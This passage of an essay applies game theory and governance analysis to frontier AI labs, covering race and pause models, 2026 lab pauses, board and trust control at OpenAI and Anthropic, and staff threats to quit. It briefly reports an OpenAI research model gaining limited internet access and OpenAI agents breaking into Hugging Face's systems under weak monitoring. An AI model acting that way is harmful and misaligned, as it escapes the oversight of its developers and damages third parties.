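The lower boundary is the 5% just derived. The upper boundary is (1 − *g*)α, or 15% here, which is the annual profit growth a leading firm gives up by dropping back to the threshold. Dropping back removes the danger for the moment, even if the rival keeps racing behind it, and the rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way. If the hazard is higher than (1 − *g*)α, a leader will slow down whatever its rival does, so a plan by both firms to race in all circumstances is not an equilibrium.

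Between 5% and 15%, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither gains by pacing if the other will race anyway.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model because a firm that paces itself gives up less growth. If the hazard is constant, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one boundary from 5% to 2% and the other from 15% to 6%. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

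In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader also has to give up its lead, waiting for its rival to catch up before the two move forward together. If safety is too far behind, they never start pacing. At a constant hazard of 8%, two level firms would pause for safety to catch up only if that took less than about 2.3 years. Otherwise they would rather race forever, because during a pause they are still exposed to the danger from what they have already built.

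Cooperation between the firms can be unsafe for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh found that when firms can base their choices on the whole history of the race, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development. Both get a higher payoff than they would from pacing, but the public bears a risk that pacing avoids. This equilibrium requires *r* + λ < α, which holds in the example at a hazard of 8%.

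### Progress that a rival can't see

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. Real labs keep their newest models internal for a while, so Fudenberg and Koh also studied the case where a rival sees a model only when it is deployed, after a fixed lag. If *g* is 0.5, a firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. Its rival may then start racing too, but it can't close the gap.

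Pacing can remain stable with a longer lag when the hazard is higher. In the example, any lag makes pacing unstable at a hazard of 5%. Pacing is stable with a lag of up to about one year at 6%, up to about three years at 8%, and of any length at 15% or more. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

A firm can therefore gain by revealing its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through an outside evaluator embedded in the company, such as the research organisation METR. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this knowledge makes the race safer because firms can respond when they see a rival speed up.

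### When stopping is permanent

In that model, the threat to start racing again is much of what restrains the labs. A month earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had studied firms that cannot make this threat. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it has, but a rival that continues will erode those profits, and the danger lasts until both have stopped.

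If both firms are rational, know this about each other and immediately see each other's decisions, the race always ends somewhere between two limits. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop if it assumed that its rival would advance no further. A rational firm won't go past the upper limit, because the risk isn't worth taking even under that optimistic assumption.

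In one example, the prize grows with technology and the firms compete for shares of it. When the firms are level, each unit of technology raises profit at a rate of 0.3 through the size of the prize and 0.5 through the share, or 0.8 in total. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises by about half with each unit. It reaches 0.8 after 3.5 units, so 3.5 units is the upper limit. A firm whose rival was still at the start would stop after 1.9 units, because it would have little share left to win.

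Neither firm goes past the upper limit because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too, since no remaining gain is worth the risk. This reasoning holds only if each firm can learn quickly and reliably that the other has stopped.

If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. Both want the race to end, but each wants the other to stop first, so the game becomes a *war of attrition*. When delays are very long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. When delays are short enough, and some further conditions on payoffs hold, the firms stop in every equilibrium, but they overshoot the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

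How slow news must be for firms to keep racing depends on what is at stake. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a racing firm can expect disaster after about a year, an immediate joint stop is worth 10 and racing forever is worth 1.2. Racing forever is an equilibrium there only if news takes more than 15 years on average, because a joint stop is worth so much more that a firm would stop even for a small chance that its rival will notice in time.

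Doubts about a rival do more damage. In the same example, let news take two years on average, and let each firm think the other may be a type that never stops. If a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, there is an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever. This limit falls as trust grows, and is about 4% when trust reaches 50%. The thresholds are low because the example makes a joint stop so valuable. A rival that really never stops still brings on the disaster.

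Faster news about a rival can even prevent restraint. When each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, stopping together is an equilibrium if each takes around three years to learn whether the other has stopped. If the news takes one year, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a firm loses little by racing on while it waits to find out. If it takes less than about seven months, restraint becomes possible again, since a firm that stops first can count on a quick response. A government or evaluator that improved monitoring only a little could therefore make matters worse between labs that deeply distrust each other.

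### Warnings that look like tactics

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. In practice, one lab may find evidence of danger that its rivals haven't seen, and it has a competitive reason to make that evidence sound alarming.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) models two labs, each with a private warning system. Each lab decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because the labs fear losing their place in the race, they require too high a level of risk before they act. This creates a "hysteresis trap", in which even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. A lab that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe also undermines trust in the evidence it shares.

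For example, suppose a lab will start a safety project only if it thinks the risk of disaster is above 20%, and it believes the true risk is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. Its rival would gain from slowing it down, so the rival will warn that the risk is 30% whichever is true. The warning therefore carries no information, and the lab's estimate stays at 17.5%. Now suppose the lab's own tests would expose a false warning half the time. A warning that passes those tests is twice as likely to be true as false, so the lab's estimate rises to about 22% and it starts the project.

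This fits another of the model's results, that a warning is most credible to a rival that is close to being able to verify it. A lab far ahead of the others may therefore have the most trouble convincing them of a danger, even if it is the first to see it.

### Pausing alone, and pausing on a condition

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander started an argument about whether a lab that fears catastrophe should stop even if nobody follows. In his post *Against SURA*, he attacked a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that safety-minded companies have a moral duty to stop whether or not they expect the race to continue without them (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

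Alexander supports a pause by everyone. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. But Alexander thinks a global pause will probably fail, and the fallback is for careful labs to stay ahead and use their lead to make powerful AI safe before less careful labs catch up. A lab that had stopped for good would have no lead to use. Mowshowitz rejects much of Alexander's post but calls the need to prepare for a pause failing its strongest point.

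The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered that this argument misses the better kinds of pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a plan in which a lab stops its capability research on terms that suit its own organisation and moves the staff to safety work and products. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the lab resumes training.

The Fudenberg and Koh example, with a constant hazard of 8%, illustrates how much that last condition matters. Suppose two firms are level at the safety threshold and one considers slowing to the safe pace, while racing is worth 7.7 to it. If it slows and its rival follows at once, both get 10. If its rival never follows and it never speeds up again, it gets 3.6. It should therefore slow down for good only if it is at least 64% sure that its rival will follow. If it instead plans to return to racing after three months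 without a response, it would still get 7.4 if the attempt failed, so it needs to be only 11% sure. The rival also has a reason to follow, since it would get 10 by doing so and 7.9 by racing through the three months.

On these figures, Irving's version of the pause is better than the permanent one, but only if the rival can see what the other lab is doing. If labs learned about each other's internal work a year late, the trial would end before the rival found out about it.

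Irving also disputes the game theory in Alexander's post, arguing that a lab's promise to pause if its rivals do is not always easier to obtain than a pause by that lab alone. The promise would commit the lab to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, and Irving says companies rarely do that. Irving's own plan has the same problem, since the lab must eventually judge whether its pause has worked, but the plan postpones that judgement until the rivals have had something concrete to respond to.

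Much of the remaining disagreement is about who should lead. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends on how far the frontier has moved, not on which firm moved it. Alexander's fallback makes sense only if a careful leader is safer than a careless one, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that the fallback amounts to the openly nationalist case for acceleration, since in both a group that trusts itself hurries to build dangerous AI before others can. The fallback would also give a reason to race to any lab that considers itself the careful one.

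The fallback also requires a lead long enough to be useful. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique by a pseudonymous writer, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the start-up Mechanize, sides with Alexander, arguing that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies. If the leaders are only weeks ahead, even a short pause could lose them their lead, but keeping it would also give them time for very little safety work.

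### The pauses and delays of 2026

Lab executives have since made statements that provide some evidence about the payoffs these models assume. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would want to carry on even if its rivals paused, so the answers suggest an assurance game, though neither executive had to give anything up by answering this way. Rival chief executives' support for Amodei's September call does little to distinguish the two games, because joint restraint beats joint racing in both.

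OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It restarted after eleven days, so at least a short stop is reversible, as *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes and *Racing to Ruin* does not. The episode fits less well with the hidden-progress version of the game-theoretic model, in which an AI model creates no danger until its developer deploys it. It is also weak evidence about mutual restraint, because OpenAI was responding to its own problem and not to a rival's move.

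On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Other research continued. The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thought was a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

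Fudenberg and Koh model each firm as having a single speed, but Anthropic could hold back one activity for six weeks while its overall progress barely slowed. A rival that saw this delay and matched it week for week would be copying a largely symbolic measure. A less conspicuous measure in the same announcement might have more effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If it did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of that research, and about four weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends as a legal requirement, he estimates a median delay of about two months to the first milestone and three and a half to five months to the second. These forecasts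 come from the group's own model and have wide uncertainty.

To verify a measure like this, a rival would need to know how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, which is close to the remedy Fudenberg and Koh propose for hidden progress. A lab could also admit such evaluators voluntarily.

The assumption of a known safety threshold is harder to defend. In the model, pacing means staying exactly at a threshold that both firms can see. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in principle, what a convincing argument for the safety of a model with dangerous capabilities would look like. Westover adds that a lab that waits until it is near the threshold may be unable to stop in time. Two labs that place the threshold differently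 could each believe that they are pacing and that the other has started to race.

In the model, safety also advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Anthropic said it would use its delay to improve security and alignment, and Irving's plan would move capability researchers to safety work. If such efforts succeed, a pause both raises the threshold and holds back the frontier, and Fudenberg and Koh's conditions understate how much the firms gain from slowing down.

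Two American labs could meet all of these conditions and still face competitors outside their arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Amodei opposes stopping AI development entirely, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland replies that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He concludes that the slowdown has to be international. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

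## Can a board with a public mission overrule its investors?

A lab that slows down gives up profit that its investors expected. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some power over such decisions to people whom investors did not choose and who may put the company's public mission above profit. Fried and Reiter (2026) call these people *mission guardians* in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. A guardian's power in practice depends on how investors, founders and staff can respond.

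### Decisions that a contract leaves open

A lab and its investors can't settle every conflict in advance, because nobody can write a contract that says what the lab will do in every situation. Investors who signed an agreement in 2021 could not have listed the abilities of models that did not yet exist, and a court would struggle to judge whether a lab had been careful enough. Economists call a contract with such gaps *incomplete*. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that the important question is then who holds the *control rights*, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990.

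Control rights matter because of a problem called *hold-up*. Suppose a lab could spend 30 on adapting its software to one cloud company's chips. The work would create 50 of extra value, but only on those chips. Once the lab has spent the money, the cloud company can demand new terms. If the two split the 50 evenly, the lab gets 25, which is less than it spent. The lab foresees this and doesn't do the work, even though the two companies together would have gained 20.

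If the lab owned the chips, it would keep the whole 50 and go ahead. But the cloud company's engineers would have less reason to improve the data centre, because the lab could demand a share of the gains. In this theory, control should go to the side whose investment matters more.

Investors in a lab run the same risk. Once the lab has spent their money on training a model, the investors can't take it back, and whoever controls the lab decides what happens to the model.

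### Why mission value does not attract investors

In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modeled a founder who has a project but no money, and an investor who has money and cares only about financial returns. The founder also values things about the project that can't be turned into cash, which at an AI lab could include progress on a public mission.

Suppose a lab needs to raise 80 from investors and can follow one of two plans. Investors receive the profit, and the board cares about the mission.

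| Plan | Profit | Mission value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Fast | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the board has control, it chooses the cautious plan. Investors could offer it money to switch plans, but they would gain only 40 and the board would lose 50, so they can't offer enough. The investors foresee that they will get back only 60 of their 80 and refuse to invest, so the lab carries out neither plan.

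If investors have control, they put in the money and choose the fast plan. Switching to the cautious plan would lose them 40 but is worth 50 to the board, so the board would be willing to compensate them. But it has no cash, and even if it gave investors everything the cautious plan earns, they would get only 60, compared with 100 from the fast plan. After subtracting the initial investment of 80, the fast plan produces a total gain of 20, while the cautious plan would have produced 30, including the 50 it is worth to the board.

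Investors can use money to get a concession from the board, but the board can't use mission value to get one from them. If a donor who cares about the mission gave the lab 20, investors would have to put in only 60, which the cautious plan repays, and the board could keep control.

The conflict also disappears if caution is profitable enough. If the cautious plan brought in 85, investors would fund a board-controlled lab. Investors who buy shares in such a lab may therefore expect the board to give in to them, or expect caution to reduce profits only slightly.

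### Control that changes hands

Aghion and Bolton found that the two sides can sometimes do better if control depends on an event that a court could verify. With ordinary debt, for example, the owner runs the company while it makes its payments, and the lender gains power over it if it defaults.

A lab's contract could base control on safety tests instead of loan payments. Suppose there is a 50% chance that tests will find dangerous capabilities. If they do, the two plans have the values in the table. If they don't, caution achieves less, so its mission value is only 10, and the fast plan has the higher total value, 100 against 70. The contract gives control to the board after a bad result and to investors after a clean one. Investors then get either 60 or 100 with equal probability. The average of 80 is just enough for them to invest, and the lab follows the better plan in both cases.

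Even here, investors would not put up the money if the board had permanent control. After a clean result, they could persuade the board to speed up, but only by compensating it for the 10 of mission value it would lose. They would then keep at most 90, and their average return would be at most 75.

Investors will not always accept a shift in control, though. If the chance of a bad result is 60% instead of 50%, they would receive 76 on average, so they refuse to invest. The arrangement is therefore hardest to finance when the technology is most likely to be dangerous.

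It also depends on tests that neither side can influence. If the tests miss two dangers in five, the board gains control only 30% of the time, and investors receive 88 on average. Investors would profit from bad tests, so they have no financial reason to pay for better ones. The contract also has to name the condition in advance, so it can't transfer control in response to a danger that nobody had thought of.

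### Who holds power at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls this company and owns 26% of it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

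The same memorandum lets a safety committee within the foundation halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. To use its veto, the committee must be willing to block a product that the company is ready to sell.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

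The foundation's 26% stake makes it less likely to waste investors' money on trivial gains to the mission. It also gives the foundation a reason to accept a real but modest danger. In the example above, guardians with no financial stake would choose the cautious plan for any gain to the mission, however small, although it costs investors 40. Guardians with 26% of the profit would lose 10.4 by choosing caution, so if they value money for their charitable work as much as investors value theirs, they would want a mission gain of more than 10.4.

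### Who holds power at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes a five-class share structure. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets out who holds each class.

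| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | At most 49.9% of general shareholder votes |
| F | The seven co-founders together | 50.1% of general shareholder votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

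Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its chair is Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, and another trustee is Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders normally choose the other three through their founders' share, so public shareholders have no real say over the board.

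Trustees can only choose directors and give advice, so they do not decide whether to release a model. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule that management must leave release decisions to the board.

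The trust can also lose its majority if one of its seats is empty. In early October 2026, the board had three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders and one vacancy in the trust's share, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). As chief executive, Amodei could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a release and the other three had not, he would have decided.

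Anthropic also allowed a supermajority of its stockholders to change the Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers, and the size of that supermajority grows over time. Lawyers who worked on the trust described this provision as a "failsafe" in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's own statement, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, says that stockholders do not need the trustees' consent.

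Fried and Reiter call this power a kill switch, and in May 2026 they noted that Anthropic had not published its full terms. The writer loops found no such power in the charter that applied before the listing and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. After the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, so public shareholders cannot form a supermajority of those votes without them.

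So outside investors can't simply vote down a cautious board at Anthropic, but the founders and staff may be able to. For now, the founders' intentions therefore matter more than the trustees'. The founders' share disappears once their voting company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Shareholders would need several elections to replace all the directors they choose, and the trust would keep its majority.

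### The case that guardians give way to money

In 2017, Hart and the economist Luigi Zingales described how a public company can lose its social commitments even if its shareholders support them. They called this *amoral drift*. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, explains their argument and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose a share in a company that behaves well is worth 60, and a bidder who plans to make the company behave badly offers 80. Each shareholder would give up 30 to prevent the bad behaviour. A shareholder who could decide the outcome alone would refuse the offer, because 30 is more than the 20 gained by selling. But a shareholder with a 1% chance of deciding the outcome counts only 1% of that 30, or 0.3, against the 20, and sells. Directors who want to keep control foresee the bid and adopt the profitable policy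 themselves. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)). The directors of a public benefit corporation can take such doubts into account.

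Hart and Zingales suggested shares with unequal votes and boards that shareholders can't easily replace, and Anthropic has adopted both. A bidder who bought every public share would still have at most 49.9% of general votes. While the founders' share exists, Anthropic is therefore well protected against the kind of amoral drift Hart and Zingales described, which happens through a takeover.

The Harvard Law Review article argues that these defences guard against the wrong people. Labs depend on large technology companies for computing power and on a small number of skilled staff. If these suppliers and staff also own part of the future profit, they become what the article calls *superstakeholders*, with both a reason and the means to oppose costly caution. An engineer whose shares would be worth $10 million under the fast plan and $6 million under the cautious one would lose $4 million by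 supporting caution. Some engineers would accept that loss, but a board would be unwise to assume that most would.

Investors without votes also have power if a lab needs more money later. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who points out that investors can use *staged financing*, paying in instalments, to press a lab to give safety a lower priority. Suppose investors in the example pay 10 at the start and owe another 70 when the first model works. The board then announces the cautious plan. Investors would get only 60 back for the additional 70, so their threat to withhold it is credible. The board must choose the fast plan or close the lab, and it chooses the fast plan if it values the lab's survival at all. Investors can foresee this, so they are willing to pay the first 10 even though the board formally has control.

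The outcome depends on the size of the last instalment. If investors had already paid 50 and owed only 30, their threat to withhold the 30 would not be credible. They would pay it even for the cautious plan, because getting 60 for 30 is better than walking away with nothing. But they could work this out at the start, and would refuse to pay the first 50.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October 2026, so no investor could have closed the company that month by withholding money. But Anthropic had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. It will therefore still depend on investors who want a return. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some of them may pay less for the shares because of the company's duty to the public. That would make costly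 decisions in favour of the mission harder to finance.

### The case that guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may be too weak, but think critics have neglected the opposite danger. A company can reward directors for profit because it can measure profit. It has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so it can't reward guardians for achieving their mission. If investors can't remove them either, nobody holds them to account. Fried and Reiter warn that such guardians may cause "double trouble", harming both investors and the mission.

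The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

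In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and consumers boycotted both companies. Before the contract ran out, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors' attempt to end the sales had helped make them permanent. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

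Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The dispute may not have caused all of that loss, since a large consumer goods group's share price falls for many reasons. There is stronger evidence that the directors failed to achieve their own aim, because sales continued against their wishes.

In game-theoretic terms, the directors moved first and Unilever responded. If the directors had foreseen the response and cared only about where the ice cream was sold, they would have kept quiet. They may have misjudged what Unilever could do, or they may have valued taking a public stand even if it failed. In the second case, the outcome was less of a defeat for them than Fried and Reiter suggest. Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes they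 cover.

Guardians can also intervene too much without any such misjudgement. If the mission value of caution in the two-plan example were 5 instead of 50, guardians with no financial stake would still choose caution, giving up 40 of investors' profit for a gain of 5. Anthropic's trustees are financially disinterested so that profit will not sway their judgement, but they also lose no money when excessive caution reduces profit. The kill switch limits that danger, but it also weakens the trustees in cases where caution would be worth far more than the profit given up.

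Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies may do the public little good, because rivals without guardians will take up the profitable work those companies abandon. In the example, if a rival's fast plan would undo half the benefit of caution, the mission value of the cautious plan falls from 50 to 25. The cautious plan is then worth 85 in total, which is less than the fast plan.

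### Testing two theories on three companies

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that let guardians overrule investors and whose missions conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They count OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 as a second case of double trouble. The Harvard Law Review article treats the same episode as a sign of amoral drift, because a powerful investor and the staff got Altman reinstated. Both theories can explain why the board lost, so the episode isn't evidence for one over the other.

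The choice of companies also matters. Fried and Reiter leave out the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which have outside investors but are controlled by a trust and a foundation respectively, because the missions of those bodies fit well with profit. The distinction is reasonable because guardians and investors who want the same plan have little to disagree about. But it removes two companies where guardians and investors coexist without severe conflict, and missions fit with profit to varying degrees.

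Two public breakdowns are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Ben & Jerry's board went about 21 years before its breakdown, and OpenAI's went about four and a half years after the company set up a profit-making arm in 2019. If all such companies face the same constant risk, two breakdowns in about 26 company-years are consistent with a rate anywhere from one every five years to one every century per company.

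Outsiders are also more likely to notice when guardians do too much than when they do too little, because a board that defies investors makes the news and one that quietly drops an objection usually doesn't. The private settlements at Ben & Jerry's could have been sensible compromises, or the board could have been giving in for two decades. Amoral drift is hard to refute for the same reason. If a board never blocks a release, it may have given in, or management may never have proposed a release worth blocking.

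Anthropic's case also does little to show which theory is right. Fried and Reiter expect that guardians who can be removed will be less likely to do too much and more likely to do too little, and the drift theory predicts the same. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model shows that the company will give up some speed, but its chief executive announced the delay, so it is weak evidence about the trust.

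OpenAI is a better test of the two theories because its investors have no kill switch. Suppose its safety committee finds a serious danger in a model that the company badly wants to sell. According to the drift theory, the committee will probably let the release go ahead with minor changes. Under Fried and Reiter's theory, the committee could stop the release and have this backfire, for instance by driving researchers to a less careful rival. Both theories would be weakened if the committee stopped the release, the danger was real, and the company kept its money and staff.

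The guardians could also lose their power before any such test. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list its shares at a reasonable valuation, an interviewee in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. If the attorneys general agreed, investors would have weakened the guardians without having to outvote them.

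## When does a threat by employees to quit or speak out work?

Employees can restrain a lab even if its board gives in to investors, because a lab that loses its researchers will struggle to build its next model. They can also use this power to push for less caution or to oppose the board, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. In the two-month testing dispute, staff acted as one player, and their threat to quit was credible only if they had somewhere else to go. Real employees also have to decide whether to complain before leaving and judge whether enough colleagues will join them.

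### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people in an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called *exit*, or try to change it, which he called *voice*. Clark, Golder and Golder turned this into a game between a government and a citizen in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017). In their version, the citizen can also choose *loyalty*, which means accepting the change for the worse and carrying on as before.

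The game also fits a lab whose management cancels safety tests that staff want. Cancelling the tests takes a benefit worth 1 from staff and gives it to management. Staff get *E* if they leave, and they lose *v* in effort and damage to their careers if they object. Management gains *L* if staff stay.

| What happens | Staff's payoff | Management's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave at once | *E* | 1 |
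| Staff accept the change | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| Staff object, management gives in | 1 − *v* | *L* |
| Staff object, management refuses, staff leave | *E* − *v* | 1 |
| Staff object, management refuses, staff stay | −*v* | 1 + *L* |

If management refuses, staff leave only if *E* is above 0, so when *E* is lower, management can refuse and still keep them. If staff would leave, management gets *L* by giving in and 1 by refusing. It therefore gives in only if the threat to leave is credible and *L* is above 1, meaning that it values keeping staff more than cancelling the tests.

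Suppose *L* is 3, *E* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.2. Staff object, management restores the tests, and staff get 0.8. If *L* were 0.5 instead, management would refuse, so staff would leave without objecting. If *E* were −0.5 instead, staff would accept the change in silence. If a very good job offer raised *E* to 0.9, staff would leave without objecting, even though management would have restored the tests if they had objected.

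Clark, Golder and Golder use the model to warn against judging power by what people do. When employees are quiet, management may not need them, or it may need them badly but know they have nowhere else to go. East Germany's government looked secure for decades because its citizens rarely protested, and it collapsed in 1989 after they gained a way out through Hungary. The model also doesn't imply that giving in is good, since staff might be demanding a faster release.

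When everyone knows all the payoffs, staff in this game never object in vain, but staff at real companies do. Months before OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a letter from members of Congress that cites The New York Times (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI later said that when it ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees had useful information, but they were a small part of a workforce of thousands, and executives could do without them.

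### How many colleagues have to join

Management may depend on its staff as a group without depending on any one of them. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how people decide whether to join a crowd. Each person in his model has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act first. Suppose a lab has 100 engineers. One will sign a protest letter alone, one will sign after one other has, one after two others, and so on up to 99. The first signature prompts the second, the second prompts the third, and all 100 sign. If the second engineer's threshold were two instead of one, only the first engineer would sign, although the group would be almost exactly as willing as before.

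The number of names on a letter can therefore be a poor measure of how many people agree with it. But thresholds only describe how people react to each other, not why an engineer would wait for 30 colleagues to go first rather than 10.

One explanation comes from global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme first studied in 1993. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000) explains how they work. Suppose two engineers must each decide whether to sign. Signing is worth θ to an engineer if the other signs too, and θ − 1 if the other doesn't. Not signing is worth 0. If both know that θ is between 0 and 1, they are in an assurance game, and the theory doesn't determine whether they will sign.

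Now suppose each engineer has only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ. An engineer whose estimate is below 0 won't sign. An engineer whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is about a 50% chance that the other engineer's estimate is below 0, so signing looks worth about −0.5, and they won't sign either. That raises the estimate below which nobody signs, and repeating the argument raises it further, up to 0.5. Engineers whose estimates are above 1 always sign, and a matching argument lowers the estimate above which everyone signs from 1 to 0.5. Only one equilibrium remains, in which each engineer signs if their estimate is above 0.5.

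When there are many engineers, one who is undecided about signing can't tell whether colleagues have seen more or less worrying evidence. That engineer therefore thinks any share of them, from none to all, is equally likely to sign. Morris and Shin show that in games like this, where everyone has the same payoffs, people behave as if they held that belief and chose the best response to it.

This leads to a simple rule. Let *k* be the share of staff who must sign for the protest to succeed, *b* what a signer gains if it succeeds, and *c* what a signer loses if it fails. If every share is equally likely, the chance of reaching *k* is 1 − *k*. Signing is worthwhile if *b*(1 − *k*) is at least *ck*, which means

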